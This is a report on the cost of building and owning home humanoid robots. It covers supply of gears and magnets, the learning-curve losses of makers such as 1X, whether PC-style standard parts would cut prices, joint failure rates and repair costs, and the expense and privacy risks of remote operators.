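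Evidence Engineering's *Humanoid Robots in 2026* reports that Japan makes 60% of the world's precision strain-wave gears and China 19%, and that suppliers need two to three years to expand. It projects that if demand reaches 100,000 humanoids a year in 2028, gear production would fall short by more than 80,000 units. That figure makes sense only if a "unit" is a full set of gears for one robot, because 100,000 robots with 20 or more geared joints each would need at least two million gears. On that reading, more than four in five robots would lack gears.

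A shortage on that scale would mostly hit robots that use strain-wave gears. Unitree's use of planetary gears is one reason it could ship thousands of robots while others waited for parts. Wheeled home robots have a further advantage because they don't need the roller screws that move Optimus's legs.

For now, politics is a bigger risk to magnet supply than scarcity. Making a million humanoids a year, about twice what IDC expects the whole industry to ship in 2030, would take 2,000 to 3,500 tonnes of rare-earth magnets at 2 to 3.5 kilograms per robot. That is around 1% of annual world output, but China could still stop a foreign company's production by refusing export licenses. Todd's billion robots would need 2 to 3.5 million tonnes, roughly ten times current annual output. Weight calculations based on steel leave out this constraint.

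The price also can't fall below the cost of the metal, plastic and magnets in a robot, however much experience manufacturers gain. The Boston Consulting Group expected material costs to slow the decline in industrial robot prices, and predicted about $24,000 per robot in 2025. Korus called this far too conservative and argued that 3D printing could cut the use and weight of materials by up to 75%. The Boston Consulting Group's forecast was closer, though it also seems to have been too optimistic.

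Raw materials probably set a low minimum price for a home robot. Thirty kilograms of aluminum, steel, copper and plastic cost perhaps a couple of hundred dollars, and the magnets at most a few hundred more. Turning them into precise parts costs much more, and so does assembling the parts. Evidence Engineering estimates 40 to 60 hours of assembly per humanoid. At $40 an hour that is $1,600 to $2,400, which is manageable for a $20,000 robot but too much for a $5,000 one.

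Assembly time should fall a lot, however. The same newsletter describes a line in Foshan, China, that finishes one humanoid every 30 minutes in 24 stages. If each stage takes half an hour, a robot spends 12 hours on the line. More than one person may work at each stage, and the joints arrive already built, but the 12-hour estimate still suggests that assembly won't always take 40 hours.

### Factories that wait for orders

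Suppliers won't build dedicated production lines until robot makers order in large numbers, and robot makers can't sell in large numbers until parts are cheaper. McKinsey calls this a scaling dilemma. Robot makers also can't promise suppliers several years of steady orders, because they don't know whether their robots will sell. McKinsey expects most robot makers to keep making their own actuators until orders become predictable, so each has to pay for its own machinery and learn many of the same lessons separately. Shared standards might let them pool their orders.

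Having a large factory isn't enough to reach large production runs. Agility Robotics has an Oregon plant with room to build up to 10,000 robots a year, but has built only about ten of its newest model, Nexithon Technologies reports. Its largest order is for 1,000 robots, from a customer with ties to the company. GXO, the logistics company that runs Agility's best-known deployment, says it hasn't yet earned a return on its humanoids and expects that to take a couple more years.

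One obstacle is that specialized machines are often better. According to The Robot Report, humanoids sort around 1,000 parcels an hour in the best demonstrations, while purpose-built sorters handle between 1,300 and nearly 3,000. Homes may be an easier market in this respect, since no specialized machine puts away toys or makes beds.

One way out of the dilemma is to sell to entertainment and research customers, who will pay for robots that can't do much. Unitree's profits come from these customers. The other way is for investors to cover early losses until the cost comes down.

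The learning curve gives a rough estimate of those losses for NEO. Suppose that the parts for the 1,000th robot cost $30,000, and that 1X breaks even when parts cost $12,000. At a 20% learning rate, 1X would reach that cost after about 17,000 robots and would have lost roughly $120 million by then, not counting research and remote operators. At 15%, it would need to make about 50,000 robots and would lose roughly $230 million. 1X has raised several hundred million dollars, and SoftBank could afford much more, so finding enough buyers is a bigger obstacle than funding the losses.

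If all of the roughly 10,000 customers who ordered a NEO in the first week bought one and nobody else did, the 10,000th robot would cost 1X nearly $3,000 more than it brought in, even at the 20% learning rate. Cutting the price would attract more buyers and bring costs down faster, but 1X would lose more on every robot until its costs had fallen by as much as the price.

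## Could standard, interchangeable parts make robots cheap, as they did personal computers?

1X may have to build 17,000 to 50,000 NEO robots before their parts are cheap enough for it to break even, and its competitors face a similar problem. If they all used the same joints, suppliers could make those joints in much larger numbers. Supporters of standard parts usually cite the personal computer (PC), which many companies built from the same interchangeable parts and which became cheap enough for most homes. Standard parts could probably cut the cost of a typical humanoid's parts by about a quarter. A price drop like the PC's is very unlikely, because much of that drop came from better chips, and most of the money in a robot goes into motors and gears.

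### How the comparison arose

Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, made the comparison famous in *A Robot in Every Home* (2007), where he argued that robotics resembled the computer industry of the mid-1970s. Factory robots were like mainframes, the big, expensive computers that large organizations used, and robot vacuums and toys were like the early machines that hobbyists tinkered with. Engineers building a new robot usually had to start from scratch, because very little of the code for one robot worked on another.

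Early computers often could not run each other's programs. Bill Gates credited much of the PC's success to Microsoft BASIC, a programming language that let people run a program written for one machine on another. Microsoft hoped to repeat that success with Robotics Studio, a set of programming tools it introduced at a trade conference in June 2006. *Tech Standards Could Be Robotics Road Map to Success* (Spooner, 2006) reports that other executives at the conference also wanted standards like the PC industry's, though several warned against rushing. Microsoft closed its robotics group in 2014.

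When Gates made the comparison, he imagined separate machines that would clean floors, fold laundry and hand out medicine, rather than one general-purpose home robot. The family's PC would do the difficult computing for all of them.

Researchers at Stanford wanted one machine for many jobs. Stanford Engineering's *Project aims to accelerate development of personal robotics* describes their prototype, which had two arms that could each hold about 12 pounds. Kenneth Salisbury, who led the project, wanted other people to write applications for it, as they had for the PC, and imagined customers buying programs such as "Leaf Raker 3.0" at an electronics store. He estimated that the $50,000 prototype would cost $10,000 to $15,000 if it came into mass use.

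Keenan Wyrobek, one of the Stanford students, later helped run the PR2 project at Willow Garage. The PR2 had interchangeable arms, grippers and sensors, and Wyrobek hoped that other companies would make better ones. According to Scientific American's *Open-source personal robotics seeks a community to make it affordable*, Willow Garage expected standard components to bring down the $400,000 price over time, as they had with PCs. It offered the robot for $280,000 to people who had contributed useful open-source code. But it built only dozens of PR2s, far too few to support an industry of parts makers.

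### What happened with the PC

IBM launched its PC in August 1981. To finish it in about a year, a small team bought most of the parts from other companies, including the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft. IBM also published the circuit diagrams so that other companies could make add-on cards. The main part it kept to itself was the BIOS, a small program that connects the operating system to the hardware. Compaq's engineers wrote their own version, and in 1983 the company began selling a computer that ran the same software as IBM's. Many other companies then sold their own "clones".

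Modular computers existed before the PC. Harvard Gazette's *The impact of modularity on the computer industry* (2000) traces them to IBM's System/360 of the 1960s, a family of mainframes that shared a design. Before that, IBM had to design each new computer from scratch. The PC went further, because other companies could make almost every part of it, or the whole machine.

*External Economies and Economic Progress* (2011), a history of the microcomputer industry, argues that the most successful products made the most use of outside suppliers, and that the greatest failures came from companies that bypassed them.

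The best price data come from *Price and Quality of Desktop and Mobile Personal Computers* (Berndt, Dulberger and Rappaport, 2000), which covers about 9,000 prices and specifications for PCs sold in the United States between 1976 and 1999. The table shows the averages for desktop models.

| Year | Average price | Processor speed | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | $2,243 | 2.4 MHz | 0.03 MB |
| 1988 | $2,992 | 12.7 MHz | 0.9 MB |
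| 1991 | $4,436 | 21 MHz | 2.1 MB |
| 1993 | $2,527 | 34 MHz | 4.0 MB |
| 1999 | $1,255 | 414 MHz | 70 MB |

Berndt and colleagues estimated how much buyers paid for speed, memory and disk space, and used this to adjust computer prices for quality. The adjusted price of desktops fell by about 27% a year, or roughly 1,600-fold over the period studied.

The price that people actually paid fell much less. The average desktop model cost a third more in 1988 than in 1981. In today's money, the average fell from roughly $8,000 in 1981, about the price of Isaac 1, to roughly $2,500 in 1999. If NEO's price fell at the same rate, it would still cost about $6,000 after 18 years. These averages count every model equally, however many it sold, and the source switches from mostly advertised prices to list prices in 1989, which exaggerates the rise to 1991. Even so, most of the progress in PCs went into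 better machines rather than lower prices.

Competition from clones explains some of the later fall in PC prices. In 1992 the big brands cut their list prices to match their rivals' prices, and the average list price fell 43% between 1991 and 1993. Competition could also push down the prices of Unitree's humanoids, on which the company earns a 63% gross margin. It can't lower the price of the first NEOs much, because 1X will probably sell them at a loss.

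### The argument for standard robot parts

The case for repeating this with robots has four premises:

1. Fixed interfaces between parts let many companies compete to make each part.
2. Robot makers that use the same parts pool their orders, so suppliers can make each part in larger numbers.
3. An open platform attracts people who write software for it.
4. Competition and larger numbers then make the parts much cheaper, as they did for the PC.

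Each of these arguments has some merit, but the comparison with the PC is weakest on the price of the parts, which matters most.

### Chips improved faster than gears can

Figures from Berndt and colleagues imply that computer prices, adjusted for quality, were already falling by about 16% or 17% a year between 1976 and 1981, before the open standard arrived. Between 1981 and 1988 they fell by 24% to 32% a year, depending on the method. The standard may therefore have sped up the decline, although The Shape of Code's *how has the price of a computer changed over time* (2025) doubts that the simple machines sold before the IBM PC are comparable with later ones.

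Mainframe makers mostly sold complete systems of their own design, yet Berndt and colleagues cite an estimate that mainframe prices, adjusted for quality, fell by 22% a year from 1951 to 1984. That is close to the PC's 27%, so computers could become cheaper very quickly without an open standard.

Mainframes and PCs were both built with electronics. In *The Role of Semiconductor Inputs in IT Hardware Price Decline*, Aizcorbe, Flamm and Khurshid (2001) estimated how much of the fall in computer prices came from chips by multiplying chips' share of a computer's production cost, excluding fixed costs, by the fall in chip prices. For 1998, with chips at 30% to 45% of that cost, they found that chips explained about 40% to 59% of the fall in computer prices.

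The contribution of chips to the improvement in computers depends heavily on their share of a computer's content, which nobody knew precisely. Flamm told a workshop that chips would explain about half the improvement if that share were 15% to 20%, and nearly all of it at 40%, according to the National Academies' *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002). The rest of the fall in computer prices comes partly from better disk drives and competition between computer makers.

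Electronics make up a much smaller share of a robot than of a personal computer. McKinsey estimates that computing accounts for 10% to 15% of the cost of a humanoid's parts. Aizcorbe and colleagues found that the prices of chips used in computers fell by 32% a year between 1992 and 1999. If a robot's computer got cheaper that quickly and nothing else did, the robot's parts would cost only 3% to 5% less after a year. Even if the computer were free, parts that now total $30,000 would still cost at least $25,500.

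Chips got cheaper mainly because engineers kept making transistors smaller, so each slice of silicon held more of them. A transistor can shrink because it only has to switch a signal, but the gears in a robot's shoulder have to carry loads such as a pot of soup, so they can't shrink much without breaking. Standard joints would get cheaper through larger production runs and better manufacturing, which lower prices more slowly than shrinking transistors did.

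Sensor prices have fallen more like chip prices. Gates noted in 2007 that the price of the laser range finders used in robots had dropped from about $10,000 to $2,000 in a few years. Today many robot vacuums that cost a few hundred dollars have one.

The PC comparison may still apply to the quality of robots. Buyers in the 1980s got better computers for roughly the same money, and the market grew quickly even though prices rose. If better software, which doesn't require standard joints, let a $20,000 robot save a household six hours a week instead of two, many more people could justify buying it at that price.

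### Why a joint is harder to standardize than a disk drive

The engineer Daniel Whitney's American military sponsors urged him to design mechanical products the way engineers design chips, from a library of tested components. In *Physical Limits to Modularity* (2002), he disagreed, arguing that chips process signals, while most machines have to transmit significant power, which limits how freely engineers can divide them into modules.

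Elements on a chip draw almost no power from one another, so each behaves the same way whatever it connects to. Mechanical parts push back on whatever drives them, which Whitney calls back-loading. Fitting a heavier hand to a robot puts more load on the wrist, elbow and shoulder, whereas plugging a larger disk drive into a PC doesn't make the processor work any harder.

Whitney also explains that electronic connectors are easy to standardize because companies can make them larger than necessary without harm. The pins that link a disk drive to a computer are much bigger than their signals require, because they have to survive being plugged in and pulled out. But the connection between two robot joints has to carry the load of everything beyond it, and any extra size or weight is a burden.

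Suppose an arm has four connectors that weigh 200 grams each, at 15, 30, 45 and 60 centimeters from the shoulder. When the arm is straight out, they add this torque to the shoulder:

0.2 kg × 9.8 m/s² × (0.15 + 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.60) m ≈ 2.9 newton-meters

That is the same as holding another half kilogram in the hand. It would take up 10% of the capacity of an arm built to lift 5 kilograms, but a third of the capacity of Nori's A3, whose arms lift only 1.5 kilograms each. Standard connectors are therefore a particular problem for the cheap, weak arms that would otherwise suit a low-cost home robot.

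Heat also passes between connected parts. A joint gets rid of heat partly through the metal around it, so a motor that runs cool in one arm may overheat in another if it sits next to a hot component or inside a plastic shell. The robot maker therefore still has to test the joint in the finished robot, even if the supplier has tested it by itself.

The Stanford prototype shows how difficult it is to avoid making parts depend on one another. Its designers wanted a PC-like platform, but to make its arms both safe and strong, they used springs to hold up the arms' weight, as in a garage door. This let them use weaker motors, but anyone who fitted a heavier forearm would have had to adjust or replace the springs.

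These limits apply to some computers too. Hölttä, Suh and de Weck (2005), in *Tradeoff Between Modularity and Performance for Engineered Systems and Products*, write that the need for low weight, tight packaging and low power consumption can rule out a fully modular design. Laptops face all three constraints. Berndt and colleagues estimated that in the late 1990s a notebook cost about 2.5 times as much as a desktop with the same speed, memory and disk space. Part of the difference was the cost of the built-in screen and battery, but a home robot also has to carry a battery and fit its parts into a small space.

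Whitney predicted in 2002 that machines like these would not become more modular. He allowed some exceptions, including motors, which engineers already bought from catalogs.

### When modular design pays

*The role of product architecture in the manufacturing firm* (Ulrich, 1995) gives the standard definitions of modular and integral design. In a modular design, each part does one job, and an engineer can change one part without changing its neighbors. In an integral design, a part does several jobs, or a change to one part forces changes to others. Most products are somewhere in between.

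In Ulrich's example, a modular trailer has a box to protect the cargo, a hitch to connect it to the car, and springs to absorb bumps. By offering different kinds of box, hitch, springs and so on, the company can make 108 versions of the trailer from 12 types of part. It would need 73 types to make the same range with an integral design, in which the curved body also acts as the springs. Similarly, a robot maker could sell 12 different robots made from seven types of module by combining two bases (wheels or legs), two kinds of hand and three strengths of arm.

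Standard parts are usually cheaper, Ulrich explains, because suppliers make more of them and compete for orders. But a standard part can cost more than a custom one if it does more than the product needs. If suppliers sold joints in strengths of 10, 20, 40 and 80 newton-meters, a robot that needed 25 would have to use the 40. The larger joint would cost and weigh more, and if it were in the elbow, the shoulder would have to carry the extra weight.

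Integral designs save weight by using one part for several purposes. Ulrich describes motorcycles that have no separate frame because the engine and transmission casing is strong enough to hold the bike together. Robot designers do the same when they use a joint's housing as part of the arm's structure.

Integral design can also be the cheapest option at very high volume, because the cost of materials then matters more than the cost of design. Manufacturers make disposable pens and razors this way. So standard modules may help most while companies are selling a few thousand robots a year, and a company that sells millions may do better with parts shaped for one robot. But Ulrich thinks the simpler development process of modular design is usually worth more than the performance lost.

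In *Design Rules* (2000), Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark of Harvard Business School argue that the computer industry grew because modules let engineers experiment with one part as long as they followed the shared rules for connecting it. Their 2002 paper, *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, treats each module as an option, because a company can adopt a better version when one appears and ignore the worse ones. The option is worth more if rival designs vary a lot, experiments are cheap, and few other parts have to change along with the module. A modular design pays if its options together are worth more than the cost of creating it.

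Suppose a robot joint costs $500, and rival designs also cost $500 on average, with a standard deviation of $50. A robot maker that tries one new design, and keeps the old joint if the new one costs more, saves an average of $20 per joint. If it can pick the cheapest of ten designs, it saves about $77 on average. If the standard deviation were $150, as it might be in a fast-moving technology, the cheapest of ten would save about $231.

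If each of the ten designs costs $5 million to develop, the industry must use about 650,000 joints of that type before a saving of $77 each covers the $50 million total. A humanoid needs several sizes of joint. If six of them are this type, the industry has to build about 108,000 humanoids to break even. Makers shipped about 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026. Competition between standard joints could soon pay for itself, but it probably doesn't yet unless the same joints also go into other kinds of robot.

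### What robot makers can already buy

Companies can buy ready-made joints without an agreed standard. Xiaomi, the Chinese phone and appliance maker, launched one called CyberGear in 2023 for 499 yuan, or about $70. This complete actuator can briefly supply 12 newton-meters of torque. That is enough for an arm like the A3's to lift its 1.5-kilogram limit, but well short of the 29 newton-meters the shoulder needs to hold a 5-kilogram pot at arm's length. Other Chinese suppliers sell stronger actuators.

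Such a joint is much like a car tire, which Ulrich describes as highly integral inside but easy to use as a module. The supplier can design the motor, gears and housing to work together, and the robot maker only has to handle the bolts, the power supply and the commands. But each supplier chooses its own bolt pattern and dimensions. A robot maker that changes suppliers usually has to redesign the bracket and perhaps retune the software that controls the arm.

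Attempts to agree on a common hardware interface have made little progress. The best-known, H-ROS, was meant to let engineers mix sensors, joints and computers from different manufacturers. The Spanish company Erle Robotics developed it with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Low (2016) reposted an article, *Soon, Fixing Your Robot Will Be As Easy As Fixing Your Car*, that compared H-ROS to the interchangeable parts in cars. The company that took over H-ROS shut down in 2019 after it failed to raise enough money.

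Interchangeable joints can work physically, at least in small robots. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Modular Robots* describes a kit called EigenBots, whose joints, links and grippers snap together without tools. Each module has a small computer and detects how its neighbor is attached. The connectors are strong enough to support a walking robot or an outstretched arm, but the robots are mostly 3D-printed plastic and light enough to run on hobby-grade motors.

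One of the cheapest open designs is the SO-101, the best-known robot arm from LeRobot, a project supported by the AI company Hugging Face. Its parts cost a little over $100, and anyone can 3D-print the frame and buy the six small motors online. The arm is cheap mainly because it lifts so little. It can pick up a sock or a toy but not a full saucepan. It also helps that thousands of people buy the same motors.

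Pooling orders could help stronger robots too. Suppose ten companies that each build the same number of humanoids switched to the same joints. Output of each joint would be ten times as large, which at a 20% learning rate would roughly halve its cost. If a robot's parts cost $30,000, half of it for actuators, the total would fall by nearly $8,000, or about 26%. This saving would happen only once, and standard joints that are heavier or stronger than necessary would reduce it.

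### Why the leaders make their own parts

Tesla, Figure, 1X and Unitree all design their own actuators, although an outside supplier could serve all four. They do so partly because orders are unpredictable and partly because no one sold suitable actuators when they started. 1X's tendon drive, for example, needs motors that pull cords, while most ready-made actuators turn gears.

The largest companies also have the least to gain from sharing parts. Suppose Unitree makes 40% of the world's humanoids and every company adopts the same joints. Production of the joints Unitree uses would rise 2.5-fold, which at a 20% learning rate would cut their cost by about a quarter. For a startup with 1% of the market, production would rise a hundredfold and the cost would fall by more than three-quarters. Both would then pay the same price for joints, so Unitree would lose one of its main advantages.

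Unitree already gets some of the benefit of standard parts by using some of the same joints in its humanoids and its four-legged robots, a practice Ulrich calls internal standardization. A four-legged robot typically has 12 joints, so the ones Unitree sold in 2025 contained about 216,000 joints, probably more than the humanoids it sold that year.

IBM's open PC design created a huge industry, but Microsoft and Intel, which supplied the first model's operating system and processor, ended up with much of the profit. IBM sold its PC business to Lenovo in 2005. A robot maker that published its designs could easily lose out in the same way, so a market leader has little reason to do it.

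A standard is more likely to come from a company that doesn't sell robots. Suppliers of joints and robot software want as many customers as possible. Schaeffler, the German car parts maker that is investing in humanoids, would benefit if several robot companies designed their machines around its actuators. Small robot makers would benefit too, but they currently buy too few joints to persuade a supplier to build a factory for them.

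### Whether an open platform would attract software

Robots already have a widely used open platform. Willow Garage's Robot Operating System (ROS) is a free set of programs that handle common jobs, such as passing data from sensors to motors. Low lists NASA and the makers of surgical and industrial robots among its users. ROS solved much of the problem that Gates had described, because engineers no longer had to write all the software themselves. Yet the PR2 stayed expensive, and almost two decades later ROS hasn't led to an affordable home robot that does many chores. It didn't make robot arms cheaper or give robots the skill to do chores such as folding laundry.

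Sharing skills between robots is harder than sharing programs between computers. A spreadsheet that ran on an IBM PC gave the same answers on a Compaq. But a robot that learned to pick up a cup with particular arms and cameras may miss the cup if the arm is a little longer or the camera a little higher.

Shared training data is probably the best argument for standard bodies. If a thousand owners of identical robots each recorded ten hours of chores, a company could train its software on all 10,000 hours. LeRobot users already share recordings from their robot arms, and Nori's plan for owners to exchange skills relies on the same idea. But a maker can get this benefit by selling many copies of one robot, even if no other company uses its parts.

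Better AI may also make identical bodies less important. Physical Intelligence trains its models on data from several kinds of robot, so a new robot can benefit from recordings made on others. Software is the part of a home robot that costs the most to develop and the least to copy. If this training works well enough, robot makers could share software without standardizing their robots' bodies, much as BASIC ran on computers with different hardware.

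### Drones, electric cars and phones

The PC isn't the only product that robots could follow, and three more recent ones have more in common with them.

Consumer drones have motors, batteries and sensors, and their weight matters. Hobbyists first built them from standard parts, and the American company 3D Robotics sold drones based on open-source software. The Chinese company DJI designed most of a drone itself as a single product and cut its prices quickly. 3D Robotics stopped making consumer drones in 2016, and DJI came to dominate the market. Standard parts are still used in the small attack drones that Ukraine's armed forces use in huge numbers, which workshops put together from interchangeable motors, frames and circuit boards for a few hundred dollars each. A drone is easier to build this way than a robot arm because each motor turns one propeller and doesn't have to carry the next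 motor.

Electric cars are the closest physical comparison to home robots, because they carry heavy loads and contain large motors, gears and batteries. Their battery prices have fallen about 90% since 2010, mainly through larger production runs and better chemistry, even though battery packs aren't interchangeable between brands. BYD, one of the cheapest large producers, makes most of its cars' main components itself and, like Unitree, sells enough to justify its own factories. Cars also show the limits of mass production, since even a small one still costs far more than a PC after more than a century of it.

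Phones combine the two approaches. A phone maker buys its camera sensors, memory and often its processor from suppliers that also serve its rivals, and most makers use Google's Android software. But each maker arranges the parts in its own tightly packed body. Google tried to develop a modular phone whose owner could swap parts such as the camera or battery, but canceled the project in 2016. The connectors in such a phone take up space and add weight, as they would in a robot's arm.

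Home robots will probably develop more like phones than PCs. Makers can buy motors, bearings, sensors and chips from shared suppliers, and several could license the same AI software, but each would still design its own arms and body. A startup could then build a home robot without developing its own motors or chips, which is roughly how small phone brands got started in China. It would save the most on parts that other robots or industries also use, and the least on hands, whose designs differ most.

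## What does it cost to keep one working, and is it better to own, rent or hire?

Earlier break-even calculations used an example running cost of $1,000 a year, which is about right for a $20,000 humanoid once its warranty has ended. The table gives rough yearly costs for a humanoid with 30 joints and a wheeled robot with 14 (two six-jointed arms and two grippers), each working four hours a day.

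| Yearly cost after the warranty | Humanoid, $20,000 | Wheeled robot, $8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint repairs | $580 | $270 |
| New batteries | $250 | $250 |
| Insurance at 1% of the price | $200 | $80 |
| Electricity | $60 | $60 |
| Total | $1,090 | $660 |

At $19 an hour, the humanoid has to save its owner 66 minutes a week to cover these costs, and the wheeled robot 40 minutes.

Electricity is a minor expense. NEO's battery stores 842 watt-hours, according to 1X's product page, so a full four-hour charge costs about 17 cents. Replacing the battery costs more. Lithium-ion packs typically keep about 80% of their capacity after 500 to 1,000 full charges, so a robot that needs one a day would reach that point in one and a half to three years. For comparison, an e-bike battery of similar capacity costs roughly $700. NEO can charge enough in six minutes to work for an hour, but charging that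 fast usually wears cells out sooner.

The insurance figure is a guess, because insurers have no record of claims for home humanoids. The table leaves out software fees, which a maker could introduce once owners depend on its updates, and remote help, which can cost more than everything in the table combined.

### How long the parts last

Nobody has owned one of these robots long enough to wear it out, so the evidence comes from makers' ratings and tests. 1X rates NEO's tendon drives for two million movements at normal load and 100,000 at three times that load. A wrist that bends and straightens once every five seconds makes 720 movements an hour. At four hours a day, it would reach two million in about 23 months, well before NEO's three-year warranty ends. A joint that moves every 15 seconds would take almost six years to get there.

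Tripling the load on a joint cuts its rated life to a twentieth, which is close to the inverse-cube relation for ball bearings. If the same relation holds at lighter loads, halving the load would make a joint last more than six times as long. A robot that folds shirts should therefore need far fewer repairs than one that carries laundry baskets upstairs.

The hands are the biggest worry, because advanced robotic hands last less than a year in heavy industrial use. According to 1X's *NEO's Hands* (2026), wrist joints for the new hands survived well beyond two million movements under high loads, and complete fingers went through millions of test movements. These results are encouraging, but laboratory tests rarely include household conditions such as pet hair, bleach or children hanging from the robot's arm.

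### Why many joints mean frequent faults

If joints fail independently and at steady rates, the rates add up. When the joints last *T₁*, *T₂* and so on up to *Tₙ* hours on average, the robot has a joint failure once every

1 / (1/*T₁* + 1/*T₂* + … + 1/*Tₙ*) hours

If each joint fails on average once in 30,000 hours, a robot with 30 joints would have a failure every 1,000 hours, or about every eight months at four hours of use a day. Its chance of going a whole year without a failure is 23%. At the same failure rate per joint, NEO, with 75 joints, would have a failure every 400 hours, or every 100 days, and a robot with 14 joints would have one about every 18 months.

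The least durable joints have the most effect on how often a robot fails. Suppose that four busy wrist joints last only 3,000 hours, which is close to what NEO's rating implies for a wrist that moves every five seconds, and that the other 26 joints still last 30,000. The robot then fails every 455 hours, and the wrist joints cause about 60% of the failures. A maker gains more from strengthening those four, or making them easy to replace, than from improving all the others.

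A failure doesn't always stop the robot. NEO could probably still fold towels with one stiff finger, but it couldn't stand on a failed knee. But the formula counts only joints, and cameras, cables and circuit boards fail too. Makers of factory arms often advertise tens of thousands of hours between failures for a whole arm, so joints can be far more reliable than in this example. Factory joints, however, are far too expensive for a home robot.

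### Who replaces the joint

The cost of a failure depends on whether the owner can fix the robot at home. The next table assumes that a replacement joint costs $200 and that the robot saves its owner four hours a week. A technician's visit costs $200, shipping a 66-pound robot costs $200 each way, and the workshop charges $120 for labor.

| | Owner swaps the joint | Technician visits | Owner ships the robot back |
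|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Labor, postage or freight | $30 | $200 | $520 |
| Time without the robot | 3 days | 1 week | 3 weeks |
| Value of the housework time lost | $33 | $76 | $228 |
| Total per failure | $263 | $476 | $948 |
| Total per year for the 30-joint robot | $380 | $690 | $1,380 |

Repairs cost almost $1,000 a year more if the owner has to ship the robot back each time than if the owner can swap its joints. To cover the difference, the robot has to save an extra hour of housework every week.

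During the warranty, the maker bears most of this cost. NEO's warranty lasts three years, and eWeek reports that Isaac 0's lasts two. The earlier estimate of 1X's costs included $3,000 per robot for warranty and support. If a NEO's 75 joints averaged 30,000 hours of use before failing, about 11 would fail in three years, and technicians' visits and parts would cost about $4,400. The joints would have to average about 44,000 hours to keep that cost within $3,000. 1X also advertises "1 day service replacement" for worn drives, which is hard to do without a technician or a spare robot nearby.

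A robot can be repaired at home only if its maker plans for it. A replacement joint's position sensor may read one degree off, which would put a hand 60 centimeters away about a centimeter from its calculated position. The robot therefore has to calibrate itself, for example by moving its hand in front of its own cameras and measuring the error. 1X lists continuous self-calibration among NEO's features.

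The part also has to come off easily. NEO's finger motors are in the forearm and pull cords through the wrist, so a worn cord may mean replacing the forearm and hand together. The swap would be quick for the owner, but the unit would cost far more than one joint unless 1X took the old one back for repair.

Someone has to keep spare parts in stock for years. Ten thousand 30-joint humanoids would need about 14,600 replacement joints a year, enough to keep a supplier interested. Nori's batch of 100 A3s would need about 70 a year, spread over several sizes. Owners of a rare robot are much better off if its joints are catalog parts that other products also use.

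Published measurements and commands would let other companies make parts. 1X instead makes everything in the hand in-house, from the cords to the skin, and argues that modular designs can't match the result. That may well produce a better hand, but owners will be able to buy a replacement only from 1X. iFixit, which publishes free repair guides, has a page for NEO with the maker's specifications but, so far, no questions from owners.

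Laws might force manufacturers to let others repair their robots. California requires manufacturers of many electronic products and appliances priced at $100 or more to provide parts, tools and repair instructions for seven years after they stop making a model. It is unclear whether that covers humanoids. The European Union's repair directive covers a list of products that includes washing machines, vacuum cleaners and phones, but not humanoids.

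A ban on Chinese robots could also leave their American owners without replacement joints. Ars Technica's *US distributor of China’s most popular humanoid robots pivots after US ban* (2026) reports that RoboStore, the main North American distributor of Unitree's models, now plans to build its own robots on Long Island. Tau Robotics, which cleans homes in San Francisco, uses Unitree hardware with its own cameras and claws, according to Mugglehead's *Remote-controlled humanoid robots start cleaning homes in San Francisco*.

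### If the maker goes out of business

A robot that depends on its maker's servers can stop working when the company closes, even if its hardware still works. In 2019 Jibo, a talking tabletop robot, told its owners that its servers would shut down. Embodied, which sold an $800 children's companion robot called Moxie, told customers in 2024 that the robots would stop working when the company closed. It later released software that let technically minded owners run Moxie on their own computers. iRobot's customers fared better because the company's main manufacturer agreed to take it over.

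Makers of humanoids are at risk of closing because few earn much from their robots yet. Nexithon Technologies reports that Agility Robotics, one of the longest-established, had revenue of $174,362 and sold no robots in the first half of 2026. Agility has since raised about $465 million by listing on the stock market, so it won't close soon, but it depends on investors.

A buyer can allow for this risk by assuming the robot will have a shorter life. If there is a 10% chance each year that the maker fails and the robot stops working, a robot that would have lasted five years lasts 4.1 on average. NEO would then have to save 4.9 hours a week, instead of 4, to break even. At 20% a year, it would have to save 6 hours.

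Owners may not be able to limit their losses by selling the robot. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) restrict NEO to personal, domestic use and forbid buyers to resell it. They also describe the published specifications as a general illustration, so a buyer can't treat the figure of two million movements as a promise.

### What a remote operator costs

The yearly cost of remote help for one robot is

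*H* × *s* × *w* / *u*

where *H* is the number of hours the robot works, *s* is the share of that time when an operator is helping, *w* is what an hour of the operator's time costs the company, and *u* is the share of paid time the operator spends helping.

Verne Robotics advertises a similar job, *Robotics Operator*, in San Francisco at $20 to $30 an hour and asks for no technical experience. The middle of that range plus payroll taxes is about $30 an hour. A robot used four hours a day works 1,460 hours a year. If operators control it all the time and are never idle, they cost $43,800 a year, more than twice the price of a NEO. If they help 10% of the time, they cost $4,380, and at 1% about $440. At 0.2%, the share in the trial of Sunday's Memo in 20 homes, they cost less than $90.

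The idle time in *u* makes help more expensive per robot in small fleets. Suppose 100 robots are working at once and each needs help 1% of the time. On average one robot needs help, but sometimes two or three do. If requests arrive at random, the company needs three operators on duty to keep robots from waiting more than about 2% of the time, so each operator is busy for a third of the shift. With 10,000 robots working at once, the company needs about 121 operators, who are busy for more than 80% of the shift. Help then costs about $1,300 a year per robot in the small fleet and about $530 in the large one.

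1X avoids much of this waiting because owners book its remote operators, called Experts, in advance. Appointments can fill an operator's day, but each one is long, so a household that books two hours a week costs 1X about $3,120 a year in operator time. The training data from these sessions should reduce the need for later ones.

Weave's five- to ten-second corrections cost far less. At five corrections a load and two loads a week, an operator would spend about an hour a year on each household, which would cost about $30. Even if Weave's operators were idle 90% of the time, the cost would be $330. Isaac 1 will cost Weave more if trousers need long operator sessions. Sacra's *Hidden Labor Costs at Weave Robotics* warns that frequent interventions would turn the company into "a service business with hardware attached", because each robot it sold would add to the labor it needed.

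Hiring operators in a country with lower wages would cut these costs. At $6 an hour, controlling a robot for 10% of its working time would cost under $900 a year instead of $4,380. But 1X has told customers that its Experts work in the United States, according to AI News. Many people would probably be even less comfortable with a stranger controlling a robot in their kitchen if that person were outside the jurisdiction of their own courts.

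### A stranger with a camera

The privacy objection is that a remote-controlled robot lets a stranger see inside the home, move around it and record it. InsideEVs quotes a commenter who thought the remote control also made NEO a security risk. Someone who broke into a robot's account could watch the owner, as with a home camera, and could also open the front door.

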